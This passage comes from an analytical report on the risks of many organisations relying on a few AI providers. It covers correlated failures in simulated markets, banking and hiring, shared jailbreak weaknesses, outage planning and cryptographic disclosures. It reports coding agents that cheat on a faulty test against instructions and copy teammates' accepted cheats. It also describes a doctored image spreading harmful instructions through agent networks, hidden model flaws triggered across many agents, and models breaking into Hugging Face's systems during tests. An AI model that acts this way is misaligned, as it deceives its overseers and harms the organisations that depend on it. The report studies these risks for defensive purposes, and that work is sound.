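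The evidence about providers is too thin for that conclusion. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a real effect, and Kim and colleagues found one with 349 models. The result for capability is more believable because it agrees with the two larger studies of test questions. But each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the *p*-values probably overstate the certainty.

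Correlated behaviour can also be reasonable. Two traders might both respond sensibly to the same analyst's report, and this method would count their response as unexplained.

The paper's formula shows why correlation matters more in a large group. If *N* traders' unexplained behaviour has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding traders reduces only the part of the variance that is divided by *N*. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor, ρσ², of 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain however many similar models joined the group.

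They then built a simulated market for one asset, in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced the random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. The models' similarity did no harm in this market because they were right at the same time.

In another version, every model received eight pieces of false market commentary in each round, claiming that the fair-value figure it was given was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42%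 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

Each run used only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether mixing providers would have been safer. The setup also made a joint mistake very likely, because every trader received the same false story and an instruction to act on it. Human traders might have believed the story too, but the simulation included none for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that one bad source can mislead many copies of a model at once. Retailers could face the same danger if their agents all relied on one company's fraud warnings.

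### Identical models that disagree

Copies of the same model don't always act alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for those who stay. Investors should all withdraw when the fund's prospects are poor and all stay when they are strong. In between, it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

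Their working paper, *Ex Machina*, describes two kinds of AI investor, with 30 active investors in each simulation. One kind used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. The other kind consisted of copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, all with the same instructions.

When the fund could default, the Q-learning investors all withdrew, even if its prospects were strong. Each default during training made staying look worse, so they learned to withdraw. The language models never withdrew when prospects were strong. When prospects were middling, they split because some copies expected the others to stay and some did not. Tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to lead identical copies to different conclusions.

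The copies became more alike when each received slightly different private information about the fund, because this information gave them a reason to settle on one expectation about the others. The original instructions had given them no such reason.

This result is compatible with what Ross and colleagues found. In both simulations, language models acted alike when the information they had pointed clearly to one action, even if that information was false. Anand and colleagues found disagreement only where economic theory also allows two answers. A bank therefore couldn't count on its agents disagreeing in a panic, when the news may all point the same way. Since every language-model investor was a copy of R1, the simulation also can't show whether models from different providers would disagree more. Disagreement also has a drawback, because it makes the total withdrawn hard to predict.

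### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Agents that behave well alone can pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November, reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish, so an agent that wrote code to pass the faulty test had cheated.

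Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' code, which the software marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The word "accepted" accounted for much of the effect. Even with no teammate's code to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

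Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer of the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared file helps. A similar problem could arise if a reviewer overturns a refund agent's decisions but other agents can still read them.

The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

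Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds. In smaller teams, a warning cut cheating to 20% if nobody had yet marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% still cheated if the software had already accepted it.

There is less evidence that the habit lasts. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' code to read. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

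Models differed greatly in how often they copied cheats. An accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and also raised the rates of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that one provider's models are reliably safer. A team of different models might slow the spread of cheating if some of them resist it, but the experiments did not test this because the networks of 256 agents all ran on one model.

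All the tasks were programming tasks with a fault that made honest success impossible. Other work can create similar pressure. For example, a retailer's agents might share a log of past claims, and one agent might get a refund approved by recording a worn coat as damaged in transit. If the log marked that refund as successful, other agents might do the same, and the retailer would end up with many false records.

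### Weaknesses that models inherit

Attackers can also make systems fail together if the same trick works on many models. One source of shared weaknesses is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This is a cheap way to pass on abilities, but it can also pass on flaws.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different attacks it takes to get past the safeguards of every model in a group. If one attack works on all of them, the group is as exposed as a single model, no matter how many companies built the models. When they trained eight models from five developers on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then from Claude Opus 4.6, the average number of attacks needed fell from 5.4 to 3.8.

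Testing each model separately would have missed much of this change. In an experiment with ten small models, the group's resistance fell by 15% by one measure, while the models' individual resistance fell by about 5%. The effect varied a lot between groups, so these figures can't be used to predict its size in other models. They show, however, that a customer who buys from two developers can still end up with models that share a weakness, especially if neither developer says which models its own learned from.

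### Is monoculture as bad as its critics say?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that several common objections to monoculture are weak. They mainly dispute the claim that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every opportunity. Raghavan is also one of the two researchers behind the 2021 result.

If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. When firms share an algorithm, a person whom one firm rejects will get the same score at the others. But the runner-up at one firm can still get the next firm's job, because the top candidate has already taken a place.

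Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire in turn. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and a given candidate comes last in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 combinations of rankings, and the same candidate goes unhired in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, the candidate's chance of going unhired is one in three either way.

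A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows that the choice of measure can change the answer. Simulated firms used language models to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had chosen at random. This seems to support the critics, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

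But when Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, successful applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The strongest applicants could choose among several offers. The firms did best when they used only the latest models from five AI companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models would, but they were also more accurate.

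Some critics fear that a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude a whole group, such as people of one race. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a shared algorithm is sure to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm won't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

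They also reject the objections that monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects or makes the system too easy to game. They think such considerations count both for and against monoculture.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several different algorithms can correct one another's errors and give unfamiliar kinds of candidate a chance, as the two recruiters did in the hiring example. They suggest that everyone could share one system that combines many algorithms, but doubt that this is practical. The failed vote on Colombian law supports their doubt. It also suggests that a mixture of today's language models may have less information to lose than critics assume, because the models already make many of the same mistakes.

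The reply about exclusion works best where the number of places is fixed, but a bank that lends to everyone above a certain score has no fixed number of loans. If every bank used the same model, a reliable borrower whom it misjudged could be unable to get a loan anywhere, whereas another bank using a different model might have approved them. Using a mixture of models would also lead banks to approve more people who can't repay, so monoculture has an advantage here too.

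That argument doesn't apply to the other risks in the same way, because it concerns who gets an opportunity, not how many systems fail at once. Misled traders, cheats that spread and shared weaknesses to attack are all dangerous because the failures happen at the same time. Suppose 100 retailers each use a refund agent with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one agent fails per day whether or not they share a model. If they fail independently, ten or more will almost never fail on the same day. If a shared model causes every failure, all 100 fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. A payment company that can easily reverse one retailer's mistaken refunds may be unable to reverse those of 100 retailers at once.

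## Do few providers make a catastrophe more likely or easier to prevent?

Relying on a few providers makes it more likely that many AI systems fail together. It also leaves fewer places from which a dangerous model could escape, and makes such a model easier to repair or withdraw. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the evidence comes from smaller incidents, experiments and argument.

### What counts as a catastrophe

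A catastrophe kills or ruins people across at least one country and takes years to repair, if anyone can repair it at all. If 100 retailers' refund agents all overpaid on the same day, the loss might be large, but it would not be a catastrophe, because the retailers and their banks could work out who owed what.

Lawyers and regulators often use a wider term, systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, find four features in older definitions from fields such as finance and nuclear safety. The harm reaches much of a system, it damages institutions as well as individuals, it may be irreversible, and it spreads in ways nobody can fully predict. They propose four levels at which AI can create such a risk:

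- One model: many services depend on it, so its biases or faults affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- Several models: they learned from similar data, so they fail together.
- A model and a platform: for example, the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale on the social network X.
- A model and an institution: for example, police forces use predictions that repeat past bias when they decide where to send officers.

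Most of these examples are serious but not catastrophic. The levels also describe failures better than they describe deliberate abuse. If a government cuts off another country's access to a model, for example, the model and the institutions may all be working as intended.

Hacker and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by abilities specific to the most advanced models. A model can stop meeting that definition when better ones appear, even if just as many hospitals use it. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, instead bases its strictest duties on the number of users, starting at 45 million a month in the EU. A count of users would miss a model that helps one person make a weapon, but it is a better guide to the dangers of dependence.

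### A faulty model acts through many agents

Suppose a developer releases an update with a hidden flaw, or an attacker tampers with it. Vendors adopt the update automatically, so within a day it reaches agents at thousands of organisations. Then something the agents all encounter, such as a particular date or a widely shared message, sets off the flaw, and they start deleting records or sending payments. For this to become a catastrophe, four conditions must hold:

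1. Many agents share the model. This is already true, since nearly all the agents in the 2025 index rely on three families of models.
2. The agents can do severe harm without approval. This is true only in part. Agents already pay refunds and change records, but only about 2% of UK financial firms reported broadly autonomous ones.
3. The fault takes effect widely before anyone stops it. Researchers have produced this in experiments.
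4. The damage gets past every limit, and nobody can reverse it. There is no known case on the scale of a catastrophe.

Most of the experimental evidence on the third condition appears in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than 40 researchers. It describes three ways in which groups of agents fail: agents with the same goal may not coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. It also lists seven factors that can lead to these failures, including private information, weak security and feedback between systems that adapt to each other. The factor most closely related to dependence on a few providers is network effects, where a small change to some agents or their connections greatly changes how the whole group behaves.

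In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. To see why that is fast, suppose each affected agent passes the instructions to one new agent in every round. After *k* rounds, the number affected is

2^*k*,

so a thousand agents take ten rounds and a million take only 20. At a round a minute, the instructions would reach all million agents in 20 minutes, before the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August procedure allowed for raising an alert had passed. Agents at different companies don't exchange messages this freely today, so the spread would probably be slower and patchier.

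Errors can also build up without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. GPT-3.5 is old and weak, so a current model would probably lose less.

The closest real incident happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incident is evidence that models can do harm nobody asked for and that people can be slow to respond. But these models were running in one company's tests, not acting as customers' agents across an economy.

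### Essential services lose a model they cannot work without

This kind of catastrophe needs neither a dangerous model nor an attacker. Hospitals, payment companies and electricity networks gradually hand work to agents and let the staff who used to do it go. Then a model they share disappears, other developers lack the chips to take on all its customers, and the services stay down long enough for people to die. Again, four conditions must hold:

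1. Essential services cannot do the work without the model. No public evidence shows this yet.
2. They lose it with little or no warning. This happened in June, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government order.
3. Many services lose it at once. This has happened to ordinary users, in June and in several outages.
4. No replacement arrives in time. This did not happen in June, because Anthropic's other models kept running.

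Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's systems and breaks other countries' codes, were among those that lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's order. Defense One (2026) reported that this could disrupt some work, but that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

Losing a model can also do harm if it weakens defenders more than attackers. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers could fully exploit such models. A company that obeys the order loses that help, while a criminal can switch to another model. This concern is plausible, but nobody has linked a successful attack to the 19 days without Fable 5.

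### Someone uses control of a model against those who depend on it

A company or government that controls a model could threaten to withdraw it, make it worse for chosen users or change its answers without telling them. Users who can't leave would have to accept new terms, and each concession could make the next one harder to refuse. At the extreme, a few people could coerce hospitals, armies or whole countries, and no court or election could remove them. The conditions are:

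1. One party can cut off or alter the model for chosen users. This is true, as both the nationality rule in the June order and Anthropic's brief hidden limit on AI research showed.
2. Those users cannot switch quickly. This is true of some. President Trump gave the US military six months to phase out Claude, and contractors struggled even to tell which of their software relied on it.
3. The party in control uses that power to extract something. This is in dispute. A judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticism, while some defence officials say that Anthropic can't be relied on when the military needs it.
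4. No rival, court or regulator can stop it. This has not happened. Courts heard Anthropic's cases, other developers offered models, and Anthropic withdrew its hidden limit after a day.

Few people may be involved in such decisions. According to Lawfare, the Wall Street Journal traced the June order to conversations on a Thursday between Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and officials including the Treasury Secretary. Jassy raised the possibility that users could get around the models' safeguards, and the order arrived on Friday evening. Amazon's researchers had found a way to do so, and no evidence suggests that Jassy acted to gain an advantage. But Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also develops its own, so it had commercial interests on both sides when it helped start a process that ended with customers worldwide losing access.

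### Why ten providers can be safer than one

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because only wealthy companies can build the best ones. A fault in one of those models then affects everyone who builds on it. An attacker who secretly alters a model used by 10,000 organisations can also reach them all with one break-in, so the largest developers are likely to face the most capable attackers.

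But a large developer can afford better defences. Suppose a single well-defended provider would have a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a year, while ten smaller providers sharing the market equally would each have an independent 3% chance.

| | One provider | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of customers affected in a year | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that at least half of all customers are affected | 1% | About 0.0005% |
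| Chance of at least one compromise | 1% | 26% |

The better choice depends on how many providers must fail to cause a disaster. Ten providers are far safer if the danger is that payments or hospitals stop across a country, even though each provider is more likely to fail and the average loss is three times as high. But ten are much worse if the danger is that someone steals a model that can help make a biological weapon, because one theft is enough.

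The figure of 0.0005% is too low for real models, which share many weaknesses. If there were also a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that worked on all ten, the chance of losing at least half of all customers would rise almost 200-fold, but it would still be only about a tenth of the risk with one provider. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend using a variety of models, watching for agents that behave alike, introducing updates gradually and giving the most important systems extra security.

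These probabilities don't cover the abuse of power. A customer with a choice of ten providers can reject one provider's terms, but if there is only one provider, the customer has to accept its terms or do without. Having many providers helps less against a government, which can give all the developers in its country the same order.

### Inspection, repair and withdrawal

A few developers are easier to inspect than many. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, it worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, which together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. If a thorough inspection took 3,000 hours, a team of 20 experts who each spent 1,500 hours a year on inspections could inspect ten models a year. Even today's few developers released more than 20 frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, which would occupy two such teams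 for over a year.

Developers can inspect one another too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models to look for problems their own tests had missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Three developers can realistically all test one another because they form only three pairs, whereas thirty would form 435.

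Much of this inspection depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. A legal expert told Bloomberg Government that the June order might discourage cooperation, because a developer that believed the government's tests were inaccurate would have little reason to cooperate if they could get its model banned. A legal duty to allow inspection would reduce this problem.

Repairs also reach users quickly when one company runs the model. Anthropic's new classifier applied to every Fable 5 user as soon as the model returned, and nobody had to install anything. The company also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This central control has drawbacks. Every user got the extra refusals along with the repair, and 30 days of stored requests are an attractive target for thieves.

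A developer can also withhold only the dangerous part of a model. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The US government asked the company to do something similar with another model, GPT-5.6 (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). With only a few companies to ask, officials could make such requests quickly.

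None of this works for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it, and Defense One (2026) points out that users can modify these models themselves. Any dangerous ability in a downloaded model is therefore permanent. But nobody can take a downloaded model away from a hospital, or threaten to, so open weights also protect against the loss of a service and the abuse of control.

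Withdrawing one company's model may not remove an ability that other models share. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws that led to the June order, and an order to an American company does not apply to that model. Withdrawal is most useful when one developer is well ahead of the others, and that lead is often temporary.

### The cryptography request

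Cryptography protects bank payments, messages and passwords with mathematical problems that are too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. If AI made one of those problems easy, criminals or foreign governments could read private data and forge digital signatures. Because the same few methods protect most of the internet, this could become a catastrophe even if no AI agent misbehaved.

In July 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic weaknesses that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and another that worked on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both safely. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought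 the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already moving to "post-quantum" methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and AI could test them before everyone depended on them.

Later discoveries were more sensitive. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

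Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, but found it unclear whether every company had agreed. On 8 December, the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' statement announced no pause, but in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer had reportedly told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography.

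The episode supports the view that having few developers makes danger easier to manage. Officials could deal privately with the companies that had found the weaknesses, and VandeHei reports that they all kept the secret for months. That gave the government time to prepare advice. On 2 December, three federal bodies urged organisations to adopt the post-quantum standards, and the next day eight large technology companies backed them. If hundreds of developers had been equally capable, one of them would probably have published or sold the weaknesses.

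It also shows the dangers of concentration. A few companies and officials held knowledge that could harm almost everyone, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal it. The public got inconsistent information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice on the same day described a significant one. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a weakness it wants fixed at home may help it spy abroad. A small research team that coordinated with the NSA would tell it about such weaknesses early, and outsiders would struggle to tell how the agency used them.

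### Can a few companies keep a discovery secret?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the theory of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argued the day after the New York Times report that governments and companies should be careful about disclosure but should not slow research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop their adversaries.

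The two companies' discoveries support Goldwasser, because each made its own without the other's help. But both are among the world's leading developers, and their success doesn't show that a company a year behind could do the same now. A temporary lead is still useful if people spend it replacing the weak cryptography. Suppose that outsiders need *L* months to make the same discovery and that the world needs *M* months to replace what it affects. Attackers then have

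*M* − *L*

months in which they can break cryptography that people still use. If replacement takes 36 months and outsiders are 12 months behind, the dangerous period is 24 months. If someone steals the discovery on the first day, it is 36 months. Keeping the secret gains a year in this example, but the only way to remove the danger is to replace the cryptography faster.

Research may speed up the replacement by making the danger clear. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move to the new standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. If they had never looked for weaknesses, they would have had less reason to hurry, and someone else might have found the weaknesses first. Finding weaknesses early also matters because even a quick move can't protect data that an attacker has already copied and stored.

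The case for a pause is stronger once researchers have found a weakness and only have to turn it into a practical attack. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Defenders would already need to act on that weakness, so a finished attack would be much more useful to a thief than to them. Goldwasser's argument is therefore convincing against a general pause, but less so against a narrow limit on building working attacks while the world replaces the affected encryption methods.

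A narrow limit would still need some public check. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without explaining why it keeps this quiet, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei approves of the government's early action on encryption. But a secret process could also protect a favoured company or hide a mistake, and both are easier when few people are involved.

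### Could a model become too costly to switch off?

The ability to withdraw a model is useful only if someone is willing to do it. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of causing harm worth *H* unless somebody switches it off, and that switching it off costs *C*. If officials care only about the average outcome, they should act when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose a model could cause £50 billion of harm. If switching it off in its first week would cost £50 million, officials should do so once the probability of that harm exceeds 0.1%. If hospitals and banks rely on the model a year later, and switching it off would cost £5 billion, officials should wait until the probability exceeds 10%, even though the model is no safer.

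Officials deciding whether to shut down a provider would be right to consider the harm to people who depend on it, since switching off a hospital's systems can kill people too. But lobbying could distort their judgement, because the customers who would lose the service know who they are and can organise, while the possible victims of a future disaster usually don't know they are at risk. The provider also has a reason to make its product hard to give up, because dependence brings in revenue and makes a ban less likely.

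In June, customers quickly lobbied against the ban. The order came on a Friday, and by Sunday more than 100 executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google had asked the government to lift it, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The controls ended 18 days after the order, but Anthropic had added a new safeguard by then, so the timing doesn't show whether they ended because of the lobbying, the safeguard or the weak evidence against the model.

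The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that governments make exceptions to their own bans for a tool they value. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the model even though its parent, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic. By August the NSA had carve-outs with the company, according to Defense One. But the blacklisting arose from a dispute over contract terms, and officials might be less willing to make exceptions for a model they believed could cause mass deaths.

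The June withdrawal showed that a new model can be switched off within hours, but it is weak evidence of whether officials would switch off a model that people had relied on for years. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so withdrawing it caused about as little disruption as it ever would. Anthropic protested that it had to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number of people who could use Fable 5, not the number who had come to depend on it.

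A developer can reduce the disruption of switching off a model by keeping an older one ready, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. That helps if only the new model is dangerous, but not if the older one has the same flaw or an attacker controls the developer's systems. If thieves have already copied the model, switching off the developer's service would cut off honest customers and leave the stolen copy running.

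## What can an organisation do about relying on one provider?

An organisation can't stop a developer from withdrawing a model, but it can prepare. It needs to know beforehand which work depends on the model, how urgent each function is, which functions must continue, and whether a second model, an older system or a manual process will take them over. It also needs to practise the switch.

### List what depends on a model

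The list has to include models inside other companies' products. After Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and vendors' documents in both test and live systems. An alias is a name that points to whichever version of a model the provider currently recommends. A company that searched its software only for "Fable 5" could miss a product that reached the model through an alias or used it as a backup.

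For each function, the retailer should record the vendor, the model and its version, the cloud it runs on, and who has the authority to switch it. Much of this information has to come from vendors. Even closely supervised firms struggle with this. The FCA found that the most capable AI exposes weaknesses in how firms map their dependencies, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience*. The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, and LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with these examples. The regulator also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

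### Rank functions by how long they can stop

The retailer that buys AI for refunds, fraud checks, stock orders and advertising might rank them like this:

| Function | Longest tolerable stop | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks on payments | Minutes | A rival's model that is already running, then fixed rules |
| Refunds | Two days | An older model, then employees |
| Stock orders | A week | The ordering formula the retailer used before |
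| Advertising | A month | None |

The law affects some of these limits. For instance, the UK's Consumer Rights Act gives retailers up to 14 days to pay a refund after agreeing that it is due, so an outage of a few hours need not put a retailer in breach.

A function can usually go longer without AI if it uses AI only to build its software. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compared a registry of AI outages with automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer traders than usual released new trading programs on the Ethereum network, but existing programs kept trading at the normal rate. Wu could not see which traders used AI and inferred its use from this pattern. The retailer could get the same protection by using AI to help write fixed fraud rules, which would keep running without a model.

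### What a second supplier buys

A service available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Suppose the retailer adds a second supplier that is just as reliable. If each is unavailable for a fraction *u* of the time, and a share *c* of each supplier's downtime comes from causes that hit both, both are down for about

8,760 × (*c* × *u* + (1 − *c*)² × *u*²)

hours a year. With no shared causes, that is 13 minutes. If a fifth of the downtime is shared, it is nearly nine hours, about 40 times as long.

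The 13-minute figure holds only if the retailer switches providers instantly. If the 44 hours were spread over 40 outages and the retailer took ten minutes to notice each one and switch, it would lose almost seven hours to those delays alone.

Real services may also be less reliable than 99.5%. Wu counted incidents that lasted between an hour and a day, and over 22 months found 838 hours of disruption for developers using Anthropic's services and 887 for those using OpenAI's. That is about 460 and 480 hours a year, more than ten times the figure in the example. Many of these incidents were not full outages, and some may have affected only a small share of requests. Across all the model developers in the registry, 27% of the disruptions for which Wu found a cause came from an upstream cloud service. A shared fraction of a fifth is therefore plausible for two developers on the same cloud, but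 status reports omit the cause 95% of the time, so nobody can estimate the fraction well.

At 600 refund claims a day, avoiding 35 hours of downtime a year would spare about 875 claims from delay. If the second supplier cost £20,000 a year to maintain and test, the retailer would pay about £23 for each of those claims, most of which would have waited only a few hours. Protection against a long interruption is worth more, because one lasting 19 days, like the one in June, would affect 11,400 claims. Even if that happened only once in ten years, it would delay an average of 1,140 claims a year, more than the ordinary outages would.

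The retailer also takes on new work and new risks:

- It has to test every change to its returns policy on two models.
- It may have to rewrite its instructions for the second model and maintain both versions.
- Two customers with the same torn coat may get different answers, depending on which model handled the claim.
- A second company receives customers' messages, and the retailer has another set of keys to protect. If each supplier had a 1% chance of leaking data in a year, using both would nearly double the risk.

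### Four fallbacks

An older model from the same provider, a rival's model, a self-hosted open-weight model and a manual process protect against different losses.

| Loss | Older model, same provider | Rival's model | Self-hosted open-weight model | Manual process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails or disappears | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The provider's whole service stops | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
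| The main model's cloud fails | Only if it runs elsewhere | Only if it runs elsewhere | Only if it runs elsewhere | Yes, if employees can still open the records |
| A government restricts every developer in its country | No | Only if the rival is abroad | Usually, once downloaded | Yes |
| An attacker compromises the gateway to the models | No | Not through the same gateway | Not through the same gateway | Yes |
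| The software vendor's product fails | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row is easy to overlook. The retailer's refund agent accesses orders and payments through the vendor's product, so a spare model is useless without that product or a replacement.

An older model is the easiest fallback to set up, because the retailer has probably already tested it. It would have been enough in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available. But providers tend to retire older models first, so the retailer has to replace this fallback regularly.

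A rival company's model can serve as a backup if all of the first provider's models become unavailable. It is less useful for checking the first model's decisions, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

A self-hosted open-weight model gives the retailer the most control, but the retailer then has to keep it running. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traced the main difficulties to configuration, deployment and the surrounding software, not to flaws in the models. A retailer that waits until an emergency to install its backup model is likely to run into these problems when it most needs the model to work. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company avoids much of this work, but the host can then change or withdraw the model.

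A manual process would still work after every loss in the table, but it is slow. With only three employees left, the retailer could process 15% of its usual claims, so it should decide beforehand which claims come first, such as those from customers who can't wait.

Wu cites some encouraging evidence about skills from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. But these employees were still talking to customers all day. When an agent settles claims by itself, employees get no such practice, so the Polish doctors who became worse at finding growths without AI may be a closer comparison. The retailer could send a random 5% of claims to employees with the AI turned off. At 30 claims a day, this would occupy one person, and the employees could take turns.

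### Practise the switch

The retailer can only find out whether a fallback works by using it. Sending a small share of real claims to the second model every day would reveal an expired key or a changed price before an emergency. Switching all claims to it for one day, perhaps twice a year, would show whether the second supplier can handle the whole load.

A fallback provider can become overloaded. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated failures during 100 simultaneous conversations. When the software retried failed requests at fixed intervals, the retries kept the fallback provider over its request limit, so no one could get through. Making each wait longer than the last, with some random variation, solved the problem.

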